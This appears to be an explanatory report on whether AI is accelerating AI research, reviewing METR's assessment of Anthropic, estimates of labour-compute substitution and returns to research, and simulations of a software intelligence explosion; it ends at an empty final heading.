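Discoveries of security flaws rose sharply in 2026. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 flaws in 2025 and 36 in 2026 by late June. For OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, the number rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 in 2026 by early August. People had examined both programs for many years, so this is strong evidence that AI can find flaws that experts missed. But the new flaws were often minor. Of the 36 in cURL, 22 had the lowest severity rating. Across all software, the number of reported flaws grew by 45% in the first half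 of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number known to have been exploited grew by only 10%, though attackers can exploit a flaw long after its discovery.

Mathematics also seemed to speed up, but the study found this hard to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers per month roughly doubled between January and July, which may reflect easier writing as much as new results. The study also checked five lists of well-known open problems and counted three problems that AI had helped to solve in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture. It called this weak evidence of acceleration.

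METR's study found no clear acceleration in any of seven long records of progress in optimisation, the field closest to AI research. These included the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train an image classifier, and the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013 with no sign of a change, and its developers credit a language model with only one improvement, a 0.6% gain in speed. In the image classifier contest, an AI system cut the record time by about 23%, but people had made gains of that size before.

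The flat records are hard to reconcile with the optimistic view. In January 2026, TTT-Discover improved at little cost on the best known results for all five optimisation problems its developers tried, so METR had expected faster progress overall. People may have spent far more on looking for security flaws than on setting new records. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing such flaws. AI may also be better suited to searching for flaws than to making efficient code more efficient.

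Secrecy could also explain the difference, because AI companies have little reason to publish methods that make training cheaper. Anthropic also limits how much the public version of Fable 5 helps with developing frontier language models. But neither explains Stockfish's record, because Stockfish is an open project unrelated to training language models. Its record suggests that in at least some heavily optimised software, either the easy gains are gone or few people have used AI to look for them.

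### The speed-up inside Anthropic

Private data from Anthropic suggest faster progress. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was accelerating research at the company, with access to internal results, staffing data and employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

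Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR also saw no strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Outsiders can't check this well because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Returns can still be diminishing when progress holds steady at twice the old rate. Suppose AI had given Anthropic a single boost in October 2025 that doubled the growth rate of efficiency, and its other research inputs kept growing as before. Under the equation for idea production, the growth rate a year later would be only 1.2 times the old one if β is 1, or 1.4 times if β is 0.5. If the pace stayed near double, either AI's contribution must have kept growing fast enough to offset rising difficulty, or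 improvements must have become easier to find.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that AI has added much more research labour than he expected, and that research effort brings slightly more progress than he had thought. Anyone who doubts AI's contribution has more reason to raise their estimate of the returns to research, unless hiring or experiment compute also sped up. Some of the acceleration in late 2025 probably had causes other than AI, but Anthropic removed the details.

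The main cause of these accelerations may be a new method, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. We would expect each company to speed up once, as they did, if Anthropic had simply adopted the method later than OpenAI. AI agents could not have caused OpenAI's acceleration, because in 2024 they were not yet good enough to help much.

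This explanation weakens the evidence that AI researchers are finding overlooked gains, but it supports the idea that new methods make further gains possible. After the change, OpenAI's progress continued at roughly the higher rate instead of returning to the old trend after a single jump. Companies were also spending much more compute on the new training, so the method explains only part of the faster progress.

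The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since early 2026 is weaker evidence of new easy gains. If gw is right, the company was catching up on existing research. The loss is also an uncertain guide to overall progress, because broader capability indexes show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

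### How far software is from its limits

Even if improvements are easy at first, software can't become more efficient forever. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that better software could increase effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude (range 9 to 17), or a factor of ten trillion.

Davidson and colleagues estimate how much more efficient software could become by first comparing AI training with human learning. A person's lifetime of learning takes roughly 10^24 operations in the brain. Writing in early 2025, they assumed that GPT-6 would take about 10^29 operations to train, which suggests that software could become at least 100,000 times as efficient. Software could also surpass the brain's efficiency, because people spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they learn from is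 poor material, and evolution had to work within biological constraints. Davidson and colleagues allow another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for these factors and take the middle of the resulting range.

They call the work a rough research note and have little confidence in the method. One operation in a model may be worth more or less than one in a brain, and most of the total comes from an allowance for improving on the brain, which is largely a judgement. Even the low end of the range leaves room for a billionfold improvement. If efficiency tripled every year, it would take 19 years to improve that much and 27 years to reach the central estimate.

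We can infer little about how hard it is to reach a limit from how far away it is. In the depletion calculation, the enlarged staff improves efficiency by one to two orders of magnitude in the first year, out of the 13 possible before the limit. If the staff then stayed the same size, it would need more than 500,000 years to reach the limit at a β of 0.5, and about 900 billion years at a β of 1.

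## How the supply of compute for experiments limits extra researchers

If a company's research staff grows a hundredfold overnight, it has far more ideas to test but the same number of chips for testing them. Suppose 1,000 researchers share 100,000 chips for experiments, or 100 each. If the staff grows to 100,000, each researcher has one chip. The speedup from the extra staff therefore depends on how well labour can make up for scarce compute.

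### Why ideas need experiments

Nobody can reliably predict from theory whether a change to a model or its training will help, so researchers have to train one model with the change and one without it, then compare them. Tests on small models can also mislead. One researcher Forethought interviewed pointed out that learning from human feedback works with GPT-3 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, writes that researchers need compute to find out which ideas work, and that compute is useless without ideas worth testing.

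AI researchers add to the shortage because they run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. In the earlier formula with separate exponents for labour and compute, Forethought's median values imply that a company should use three eighths of these chips to run researchers and the rest for experiments. Greenblatt guesses that a company with human researchers would become about 2 times slower if it lost four fifths of its compute, while a fully automated one would become about 3.5 times slower.

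Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* takes the more extreme position that a company should run no AI researchers at all unless their ideas are better than those of the best people, since the company already has more good ideas than it can test. But besides proposing ideas, AI researchers can find bugs and stop failing runs early, which gets more out of each experiment.

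### The constant-elasticity formula

Economists often combine two inputs with a formula in which the elasticity of substitution, σ, is constant:

F = [γ·C^ρ + (1 − γ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

- F is research effort, which enters the equation for idea production as R.
- C is experiment compute and L is research labour, both set to 1 at today's level.
- γ is the weight on compute. The examples below set it to 0.5.

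When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the power law C^γ · L^(1−γ). If labour rises a hundredfold and compute stays the same, research effort rises as follows:

- σ = 0.5: 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100) = 1.98 times
- σ = 1: 100^0.5 = 10 times
- σ = 2: (0.5 + 0.5·√100)² = 30 times

In these figures, a hundred times as many researchers supply a hundred times the labour. If the square-root discount for parallel work applies to labour first, they supply only ten times the labour, and the results fall to 1.8, 3.2 and 4.3 times.

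When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. What remains is a maximum that no number of researchers can exceed:

maximum speed-up = (1/γ)^(σ/(1−σ))

| σ | ρ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 7.7 | 36 | 1,024 |
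| 1 | 0 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 2 | 0.5 | 30 | 2,550 | No limit |

When σ is 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law for a job that is half sequential. Extra labour can cut the time taken by the researchers' half of the work to almost nothing, but the experiments take as long as before.

In every row, 1% more labour at today's mix raises research effort by 0.5%. The value of σ therefore has little effect on the results of small changes, which makes it difficult to measure, but it has a large effect on the results of the changes that a takeoff would bring. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* does not need a value for σ, because experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress in its model and extra researchers add nothing.

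Benjamin Jones (not the Jones who introduced λ) finds a similar limit in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), which treats research as a set of tasks that all have to be done. In his model, if machines account for 30% of research spending, making them 1% more productive speeds up progress by 0.3%. As machines improve at a fixed set of tasks, their share of spending falls, so each further improvement adds less. The share rises again only when machines take over more tasks.

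### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When chips get cheaper relative to researchers, a company that wants the most research for its money uses more compute per researcher. How much more depends on σ:

ln(compute per researcher) = constant + σ · ln(salary/price of compute)

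If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to salaries, compute per researcher rises about 3-fold when σ is 0.5 and 100-fold when σ is 2.

Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They took headcounts from a business database, salaries from financial statements and job listings, and compute prices from chip rental rates. They assumed that AI did none of the research labour in those years. They estimated that σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which implies that labour could easily replace compute.

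They then replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, which they measured as research compute divided by training compute. This gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments also rises.

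Estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, can depend on whether compute is measured in raw units or in large experiments. For example, suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to salaries, while compute per researcher and the size of the largest training runs both grow a hundredfold. Measured in raw compute, σ is 2, because a tenfold price cut led companies to use a hundred times as much per researcher. But a large experiment, which grows with the largest training runs, now costs ten times as much relative to salaries, and companies still run the same number per researcher, so σ is 0 when measured in large experiments.

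In Whitfill and Wu's model, these results have very different implications for a software intelligence explosion:

- If σ is above 1, it requires r, the returns to research effort, to be above 1.
- If σ is 1, it requires r multiplied by labour's share to be above 1, which is the correction for compute described earlier.
- If σ is below 1, it requires β to be negative, so that improvements get easier to find as efficiency rises.

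Whitfill and Wu find a negative β implausible, because a constant human staff could then cause an explosion without AI. But their conditions concern acceleration that never ends. If σ is only slightly below 1, progress could still become many times faster before approaching its maximum.

The data are weakest on research compute. A news report put OpenAI's spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments used nine times as much compute as its final training runs that year. Using the wrong ratio would not distort Whitfill and Wu's results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

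A constant ratio also means that the number of large experiments never changes in the data. The second estimate therefore depends entirely on how headcounts moved with training compute and prices, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it could be badly wrong. They also repeated both estimates with different data and methods:

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with large experiments |
|---|---|---|
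| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for other influences on prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but the estimate with raw compute is less robust than that description suggests. It falls to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently, and the estimate from 2020 onwards, with a standard error of 0.67, is also too imprecise to rule out a σ below 1. The study provides stronger evidence that the estimate depends on what counts as an experiment than it does for any particular value of σ.

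Better data may become available. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute. Several years of such figures from several companies would let economists stop assuming a constant ratio.

### Why the limit may be weaker than it looks

Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion often use estimates of σ from other industries. Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for manufacturing in the United States, which implies that unlimited labour could make AI research only about six times as fast. Davidson replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that such estimates are a poor guide to AI research. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas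 a takeoff would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. The median guess of eight AI researchers in a survey was that progress would be six times as fast if every colleague were as good as the company's best than if every colleague were of median ability.

Substitution also gets easier with time. A factory that suddenly gains workers can't use them all until it reorganises, so estimates of σ over long periods tend to be higher than estimates over a single year. AI researchers who think very fast might reorganise their work in days or weeks instead of decades.

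Davidson's main argument is that AI research has many ways to save compute that a washing-machine factory doesn't have. Researchers with unlimited time could design each experiment more carefully, stop it as soon as the result was clear, and run it at the smallest useful scale. They could also work on the software around a model, which takes little compute to test. More efficient algorithms would reduce the compute each experiment needs. Progress needs only one of these methods to keep working, whereas the standard formula treats compute as an input that nothing can fully replace.

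Davidson disputes the objection that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, arguing that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. If these experiments were the main constraint, algorithmic progress should have slowed down, but it didn't.

His best guess is that σ is between about 0.83 and 1. He bases this mainly on which maximum speeds he finds believable. He considers a maximum below 10 times today's pace implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. Because this estimate rests on his intuition about the maximum, it isn't separate evidence that the maximum is high.

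When labour is a thousand times today's human contribution, research is 32 times as fast if σ is 1 but only 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83. At 100,000 times the labour, the figures are 316 and 20. Davidson therefore understates the difference between the two ends of this range when he calls it small early in a takeoff, while labour is up to a thousand times today's level. He is less confident about the overall outcome, and gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute by at least 100,000 in under a year.

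### Whether today's mix of labour and compute is special

The maximum speedup in the formula depends on the starting point. The examples above assume that labour and compute matter equally today, so a low σ means extra labour soon stops helping. Greenblatt objects that people at any other starting point could have made the same argument. If a company had today's chips but only one slow researcher, the formula would imply that adding billions of superintelligent colleagues could make progress only a few times as fast, and real companies already far exceed that limit.

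A low σ also fits poorly with the enormous sums companies spend on experiment compute. In the 13 years since AlexNet, this compute has grown by about eight orders of magnitude by Greenblatt's estimate, while labour has grown by perhaps two after adjusting for quality and crowding. If the two inputs mattered equally at the start and σ was 0.71, compute would now be so abundant relative to labour that doubling it would speed up research by only about 0.2%. Companies would then have little reason to buy more.

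Davidson accepted this as a strong argument against a low σ for raw compute. He thinks it is weaker if the scarce input is the number of large experiments, which has not grown by orders of magnitude. If σ is 0.71 and that number stayed constant while effective labour grew tenfold from an equal start, 1% more labour would still increase the pace of progress by about 0.28%. Large experiments would be the tighter constraint, but labour would still be worth hiring, which is roughly what we see.

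Davidson also defends the equal starting weights. Companies pay very high salaries for top researchers, and those researchers keep asking for more compute, so neither input can be close to worthless. This is good evidence about small changes from today's mix, but not about how soon extra labour would stop helping. On that question, he considers slow-thinking researchers like those in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* the strongest challenge to the large-experiments version. If labour were that scarce, the formula implies that more compute would be almost useless, yet even slow researchers could use it to search automatically through many model designs.

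### Whether small experiments can find the best algorithms

Much of this dispute depends on whether researchers can discover important methods without large training runs. Henry Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed the designs of language models since 2017, including the GPT, BERT, LLaMA and DeepSeek families. They classified a method as compute-independent if it helped models of all sizes, and as compute-dependent if it helped large models much more than small ones.

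They then tested several methods on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters, a ninth of the original's size. Three compute-independent methods together gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5 times. These were layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range; rotary embeddings, which encode the order of tokens; and FlashAttention, which speeds up a model's main calculation. Multi-query attention, which the team classified as compute-dependent, gave no gain in training.

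Josephson's team estimated the transformer's gain at 10 to 50 times at large scale, and attributed perhaps 99% of all past gains to compute-dependent methods. They concluded that a company with a fixed stock of chips would struggle to find the next advance of this kind. But they also mentioned DeepSeek-V3, a strong model whose final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 31 million hours on more powerful chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek achieved this partly with compute-dependent methods, which shows that a company can use such methods with far less compute than its rivals.

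Greenblatt replied that researchers had originally developed the three largest advances in the study at tiny scale. These were the transformer, multi-query attention and mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token). Each took experiments of about 10^19 operations, which is roughly what one H100 chip performs in an hour and about a ten-millionth of a current frontier training run. Even if a method helps large models more than small ones, a small test can still show its promise, provided researchers can predict the benefit at large scale.

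He also found a flaw in how Josephson's team tested multi-query attention, the only compute-dependent method in their experiment. The method saves memory when a finished model generates text, but the team measured training loss, so their test could not show whether the memory savings depend on scale. Researchers can also easily calculate the savings for a large model without training one.

Greenblatt has the stronger argument about the transformer. Its advantage over LSTMs was already large at a modest loss, so a small experiment was enough to reveal it. But he concedes that very large advances are probably the easiest to spot in small experiments, and that companies have since used more compute to refine these methods. A researcher in 2017 also lacked our hindsight, and had to pick the transformer out of many ideas that looked good in small tests, some of which would have failed at scale.

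Extra researchers could run many more small tests but would soon run short of compute to confirm the results at larger scale. In a rough calculation, testing 1,000 ideas at 10^19 operations each would take 10^22 operations, a ten-thousandth of a training run of 10^26. Checking the best 50 at 1% of that run's size would take 5 × 10^25 operations, or half the full run. Josephson adds that leading companies' "small" experiments may use hundreds of H100s, so past progress may have depended on amounts of compute that are small only compared with their largest runs.

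### What AI researchers expected

In March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine replacing each researcher with 30 AI copies that had the same skills and each worked 30 times as fast, giving 900 times the labour. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing as before, and the copies would run on additional chips.

Most of the five named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint, and one said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. Their guesses for progress as a whole ranged from about 2 to 20 times the usual pace:

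| Researcher | Speed-up of one large project | Speed-up of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times for the next 3 years' worth, 3 times for the next 30 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly far more | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 times for the next 3 years' worth, about 3 times for the next 10 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 times for the next 3 years' worth, 5 to 10 times for the next 10 |

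Only one researcher expected more than a tenfold speed-up, so the upper end of the range is a single person's opinion. The five disagreed most about whether copies could save compute. Researcher 1 estimated that running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible would speed them up by 5%, while researcher 3 estimated a tenfold speed-up. Estimates of the speed-up from eliminating all bugs ranged from 5% to fivefold. The researchers largely agreed that small experiments would gain more than large ones, because writing the code is most of the cost of a small experiment, and researchers usually find bugs at small scale before they start a large run.

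If we count the copies as 900 times the labour and give both inputs equal weight, a twofold speed-up corresponds to a σ of 0.5, a tenfold one to about 0.83 and a twentyfold one to about 0.93, all below 1. But a discount for parallel work would also lower the speed-up, and some of the researchers may have had that in mind. With Forethought's λ of 0.6 on the number of copies, a σ of 1 gives the 15-fold speed-up calculated earlier, which is also within the range.

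The scenario was more favourable than a software intelligence explosion, because compute kept growing and the copies took no chips away from experiments. But the researchers estimated all AI progress, part of which comes from larger training runs that extra labour does little to speed up. Forethought found the five researchers through its own contacts and thinks they represent people who expect fairly fast progress.

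### The first signs from AI-assisted research

Since those interviews, AI has begun to do a substantial share of the research at leading companies, so such guesses can be compared with events for the first time. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and experiment compute an exponent of 0.45. If every employee worked four times as fast on the same compute, algorithms would improve about 2.15 times as fast. He attributes a third of AI progress to growth in training compute, which faster employees don't affect, so overall progress would be only 1.75 times as fast. He considers labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would make overall progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast.

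Anthropic expected extra labour to speed up progress much less than Greenblatt's formula implies. It said that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it was then seeing, which Greenblatt interprets as employees working about 40 times as fast. His formula requires a factor of only 5.3. If Anthropic meant the same thing by productivity as Greenblatt does, a requirement of 40 would imply a labour exponent of only about 0.25.

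Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's later estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled. She infers that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast to achieve this, or perhaps ten times by now, because the easier ideas have already been found. Anthropic employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

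If these figures are right and the extra labour caused the whole speed-up, they are evidence against the lowest values of σ, because with σ at 0.5 and equal weights, no amount of labour could make algorithms improve more than twice as fast. But they can't show whether σ is below 1. Labour that is ten times as fast makes algorithms improve 2.4 times as fast when σ is 0.71 and 3.2 times as fast when σ is 1, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates.

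However, the extra labour may not account for all of the acceleration. Tadepalli argues that a company with more productive researchers has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. After allowing for this, he puts AI's share of the acceleration at less than half, compared with METR's 80%. In Greenblatt's formula, a 2.15-fold speed-up could come from labour that is four times as fast on the same chips, or from 2.15 times as much labour and compute.

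Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding applies only to companies that can keep adding chips. If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic avoided a shortage of experiment compute partly by buying more compute, which a company with a fixed stock of chips could not do.

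## What the combined returns imply for the speed of a takeoff

A company with a fixed stock of chips can still add AI researchers, because better algorithms let it run more of them on the same hardware. If the extra researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty of finding improvements, progress keeps speeding up. Otherwise, progress jumps when AI takes over the research and then slows down.

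### Closing the loop

In the simplest case, AI systems do all the research, and A measures how efficiently they run. Each doubling of A then doubles the number of AI researchers. Ord writes research effort as the compute devoted to research, C, multiplied by A. Substituting R = C·A into the equation for idea production gives:

dA/dt = δ · (C·A)^λ · A^(1−β) = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

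growth rate of A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

Since C is fixed, only the last factor changes. When efficiency doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^λ because twice as many researchers are working, and divided by 2^β because improvements are harder to find. It therefore rises only if λ is larger than β, meaning r = λ/β is above 1.

The table below applies this to the square-root rule (λ = 0.5). As before, efficiency had been tripling every year, and a hundredfold increase in researchers initially makes progress ten times as fast.

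| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort, r | 1.25 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Change in growth rate with each doubling of efficiency | +7% | None | −13% |
| Time for the first doubling | 22 days | 23 days | 25 days |
| Time for the tenth doubling | 12 days | 23 days | 86 days |
| Time for all ten doublings | 166 days | 230 days | 498 days |
| Rise in efficiency after six months | 2,900 times | 245 times | 41 times |
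| Rise in efficiency after a year | No limit | 60,000 times | 336 times |

At a β of 0.4, the formula reaches infinity after 11 months, so it must stop being accurate before then. The three cases would be hard to tell apart in the first month, though.

A takeoff can be fast even if r is below 1. At a β of 0.7, progress slows from the first day, but the first year still brings more than five years of progress at the old rate. Without the feedback, the same staff would have raised efficiency only 22-fold.

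An r above 1 doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff. If automation caused no initial jump in the pace of progress, the growth rate would take four and a half years to double at a β of 0.4. The size of the jump depends on λ and the number of new researchers, while r determines whether progress then speeds up or slows down.

λ also affects how sharply the pace changes afterwards, because λ − β equals λ(1 − 1/r). If r is 1.25 and the number of researchers rises a hundredfold, ten doublings take about 470 days with a λ of 0.3, but only 59 days with a λ of 0.7. Two forecasters who agree that progress will accelerate can therefore disagree by a factor of eight about how long it takes.

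These figures assume that research needs only labour. If experiment compute matters too, the exponent on labour falls from λ to λα, and progress accelerates only if λα is larger than β. With λ and α both at 0.5, λα is 0.25, and progress would slow down in all three columns.

### Forethought's simulations

Forethought's forecast, by Davidson and Houlden, includes this discount for experiment compute. It starts from the earlier example of 30 fast AI copies for each human researcher, and the stock of chips stays the same from then on. The simulations draw four quantities at random:

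| Quantity | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to research effort, r (after the discount for compute) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Room for improvement, in years of recent AI progress | 6 to 16 | 11 |
| Exponent on the number of researchers, λα | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |

Surveys of AI researchers and a simple formula suggested initial speed-ups of 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because weaker AI systems will probably have found some of the easiest improvements by then. They also assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. With the median values, r drops below 1 a sixth of the way to those limits, so progress speeds up slightly and then slows down.

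The simulations gave these results:

| Amount of AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

A year's worth of progress here means what chips and software together have recently produced in a year. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that to software, so three years' worth from software alone requires six years of software progress at the recent pace. Three years' worth equals a thousandfold increase in effective compute. Using an estimate by Greenblatt, they suggest that six years' worth might take a company from 30,000 AI researchers working at 30 times human speed to 30 million working at 120 times human speed, each also far more capable.

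The one-year results depend mainly on the assumed initial jump in the speed of software progress. If there were no feedback and software progress stayed at its new speed, a sixfold speed-up would be enough for three years of progress in one year, and a twentyfold speed-up for ten. In the distribution that Davidson and Houlden chose, 60% of speed-ups are above 6 and 17% are above 20. These shares are close to the 57% and 18% of simulations that produce at least three and ten years of progress in one year. The agreement is partly luck, since feedback raises the pace in some simulations and lowers it in others.

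Feedback matters much more over shorter periods. If the pace stayed constant, only 21% of the draws would produce three years of progress within four months, and none would produce ten. In the simulations, 41% produce three years and 12% produce ten, so many of the most abrupt takeoffs come from acceleration after the jump.

Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which AI speeds up research gradually over five years before it automates the work fully. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed, at 59%, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%. This version starts from less advanced software, so they used more favourable values for r and for the room left to improve, and they attribute the rise to those values. They trust the general conclusion more than any particular percentage. They think progress over a year could easily be three times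 as fast as it is now and might be ten times as fast, but 30 times would take a major change in how AI works.

### Separate conditions for efficiency and capability

Forethought's main simulations start after AI has automated all of AI research. Tadepalli's model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* covers the earlier period, when some tasks still need people. During that period, AI can progress by doing more work per chip on tasks it has already mastered or by mastering new ones.

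Neither is enough alone, because the tasks have to fit together. If AI gets more efficient at a fixed set of tasks, people become the bottleneck on the rest. Even with unlimited AI labour, research can't exceed:

maximum research effort = L/u^(1/(1−σ))

For a given number of human researchers, how far AI can raise research effort depends on the share of tasks that only people can do and on σ, which measures how easily more work on one task can replace work on another. Tadepalli sets σ to 0.61. At that value, AI can raise research effort at most 6-fold if people are needed for half of the tasks, about 370-fold if they are needed for a tenth, and about 130,000-fold if they are needed for a hundredth.

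If AI masters more tasks without getting more efficient, human labour becomes less of a limit, but the company has no additional AI labour and only spreads the same AI researchers over more tasks. An explosion therefore requires both efficiency and the maximum set by human labour to grow faster than research effort did in the past. Tadepalli expresses each condition as a ratio that must exceed 1.

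The efficiency ratio is 1.07, the estimate of r described earlier. For the capability ratio, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons. Judging by the lengths of METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that still needed people. Horizons had been doubling every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software. This gives a capability ratio of 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22. METR's more recent doubling time of 3.6 months would raise it to about 4.1 if the share from software stayed the same.

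Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the draws. No explosions occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, while 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth produced one.

The 49% is the share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, which is weak, and Tadepalli says it isn't the probability of an explosion. The conclusion that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, but it depends on treating METR's tasks as representative of AI research. If the work left to people is choosing research directions, each doubling of the time horizon on software tasks might not reduce that work by 60%.

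The model also leaves out experiment compute, and including it would make an explosion harder. But the model assumes that AI never fully automates research, and it treats research taste beyond the best human's only as greater efficiency on that task. Both assumptions could make its estimates too conservative for a later stage of a takeoff.

### How much each gain in capability must help

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's AI already helps research enough to sustain an acceleration. They follow the loop step by step: research makes algorithms more efficient, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Progress accelerates without growth in other inputs if:

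r · e · 6.5 > 1

- r is the returns to research effort, which they set to 1.
- e is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- 6.5 is the number of points gained when the natural logarithm of efficiency rises by 1. It is the same slope as 15 points for each tenfold increase.

The condition requires e to be above 0.15, so each additional point has to raise research effort by about 15%. This threshold follows from the fact that a doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points and, if r is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research. Those 4.5 points therefore have to double research effort, which takes about 15% per point, compounded continuously.

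For comparison, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is roughly 9% compounded over 16 points. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about 48%, less than the 100% needed.

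The 9% figure could be too high for the period it covers. It relies on a self-reported gain that Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely exaggerated, and it treats researchers' productivity as the whole of research effort. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 on labour, a fourfold gain in productivity implies only about 5% per point.

But 9% is an average, so it could also be too low for the latest models. If the last eight points had brought all of the gain and the first eight none, the recent figure would be 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

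The threshold is also uncertain. It falls to 13% if r is 1.2, the median in Forethought's simulations, and rises to 21% if r is 0.73, the earlier figure that allows for OpenAI's growing use of AI labour. In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration very loose and say the effect of AI's capabilities on algorithmic progress is the most uncertain link. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

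Progress could also pass the threshold for a while and then fall back below it. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the compute needed for that process to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts, and expect them because AI is better at some parts of research than others.

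### Why the results differ

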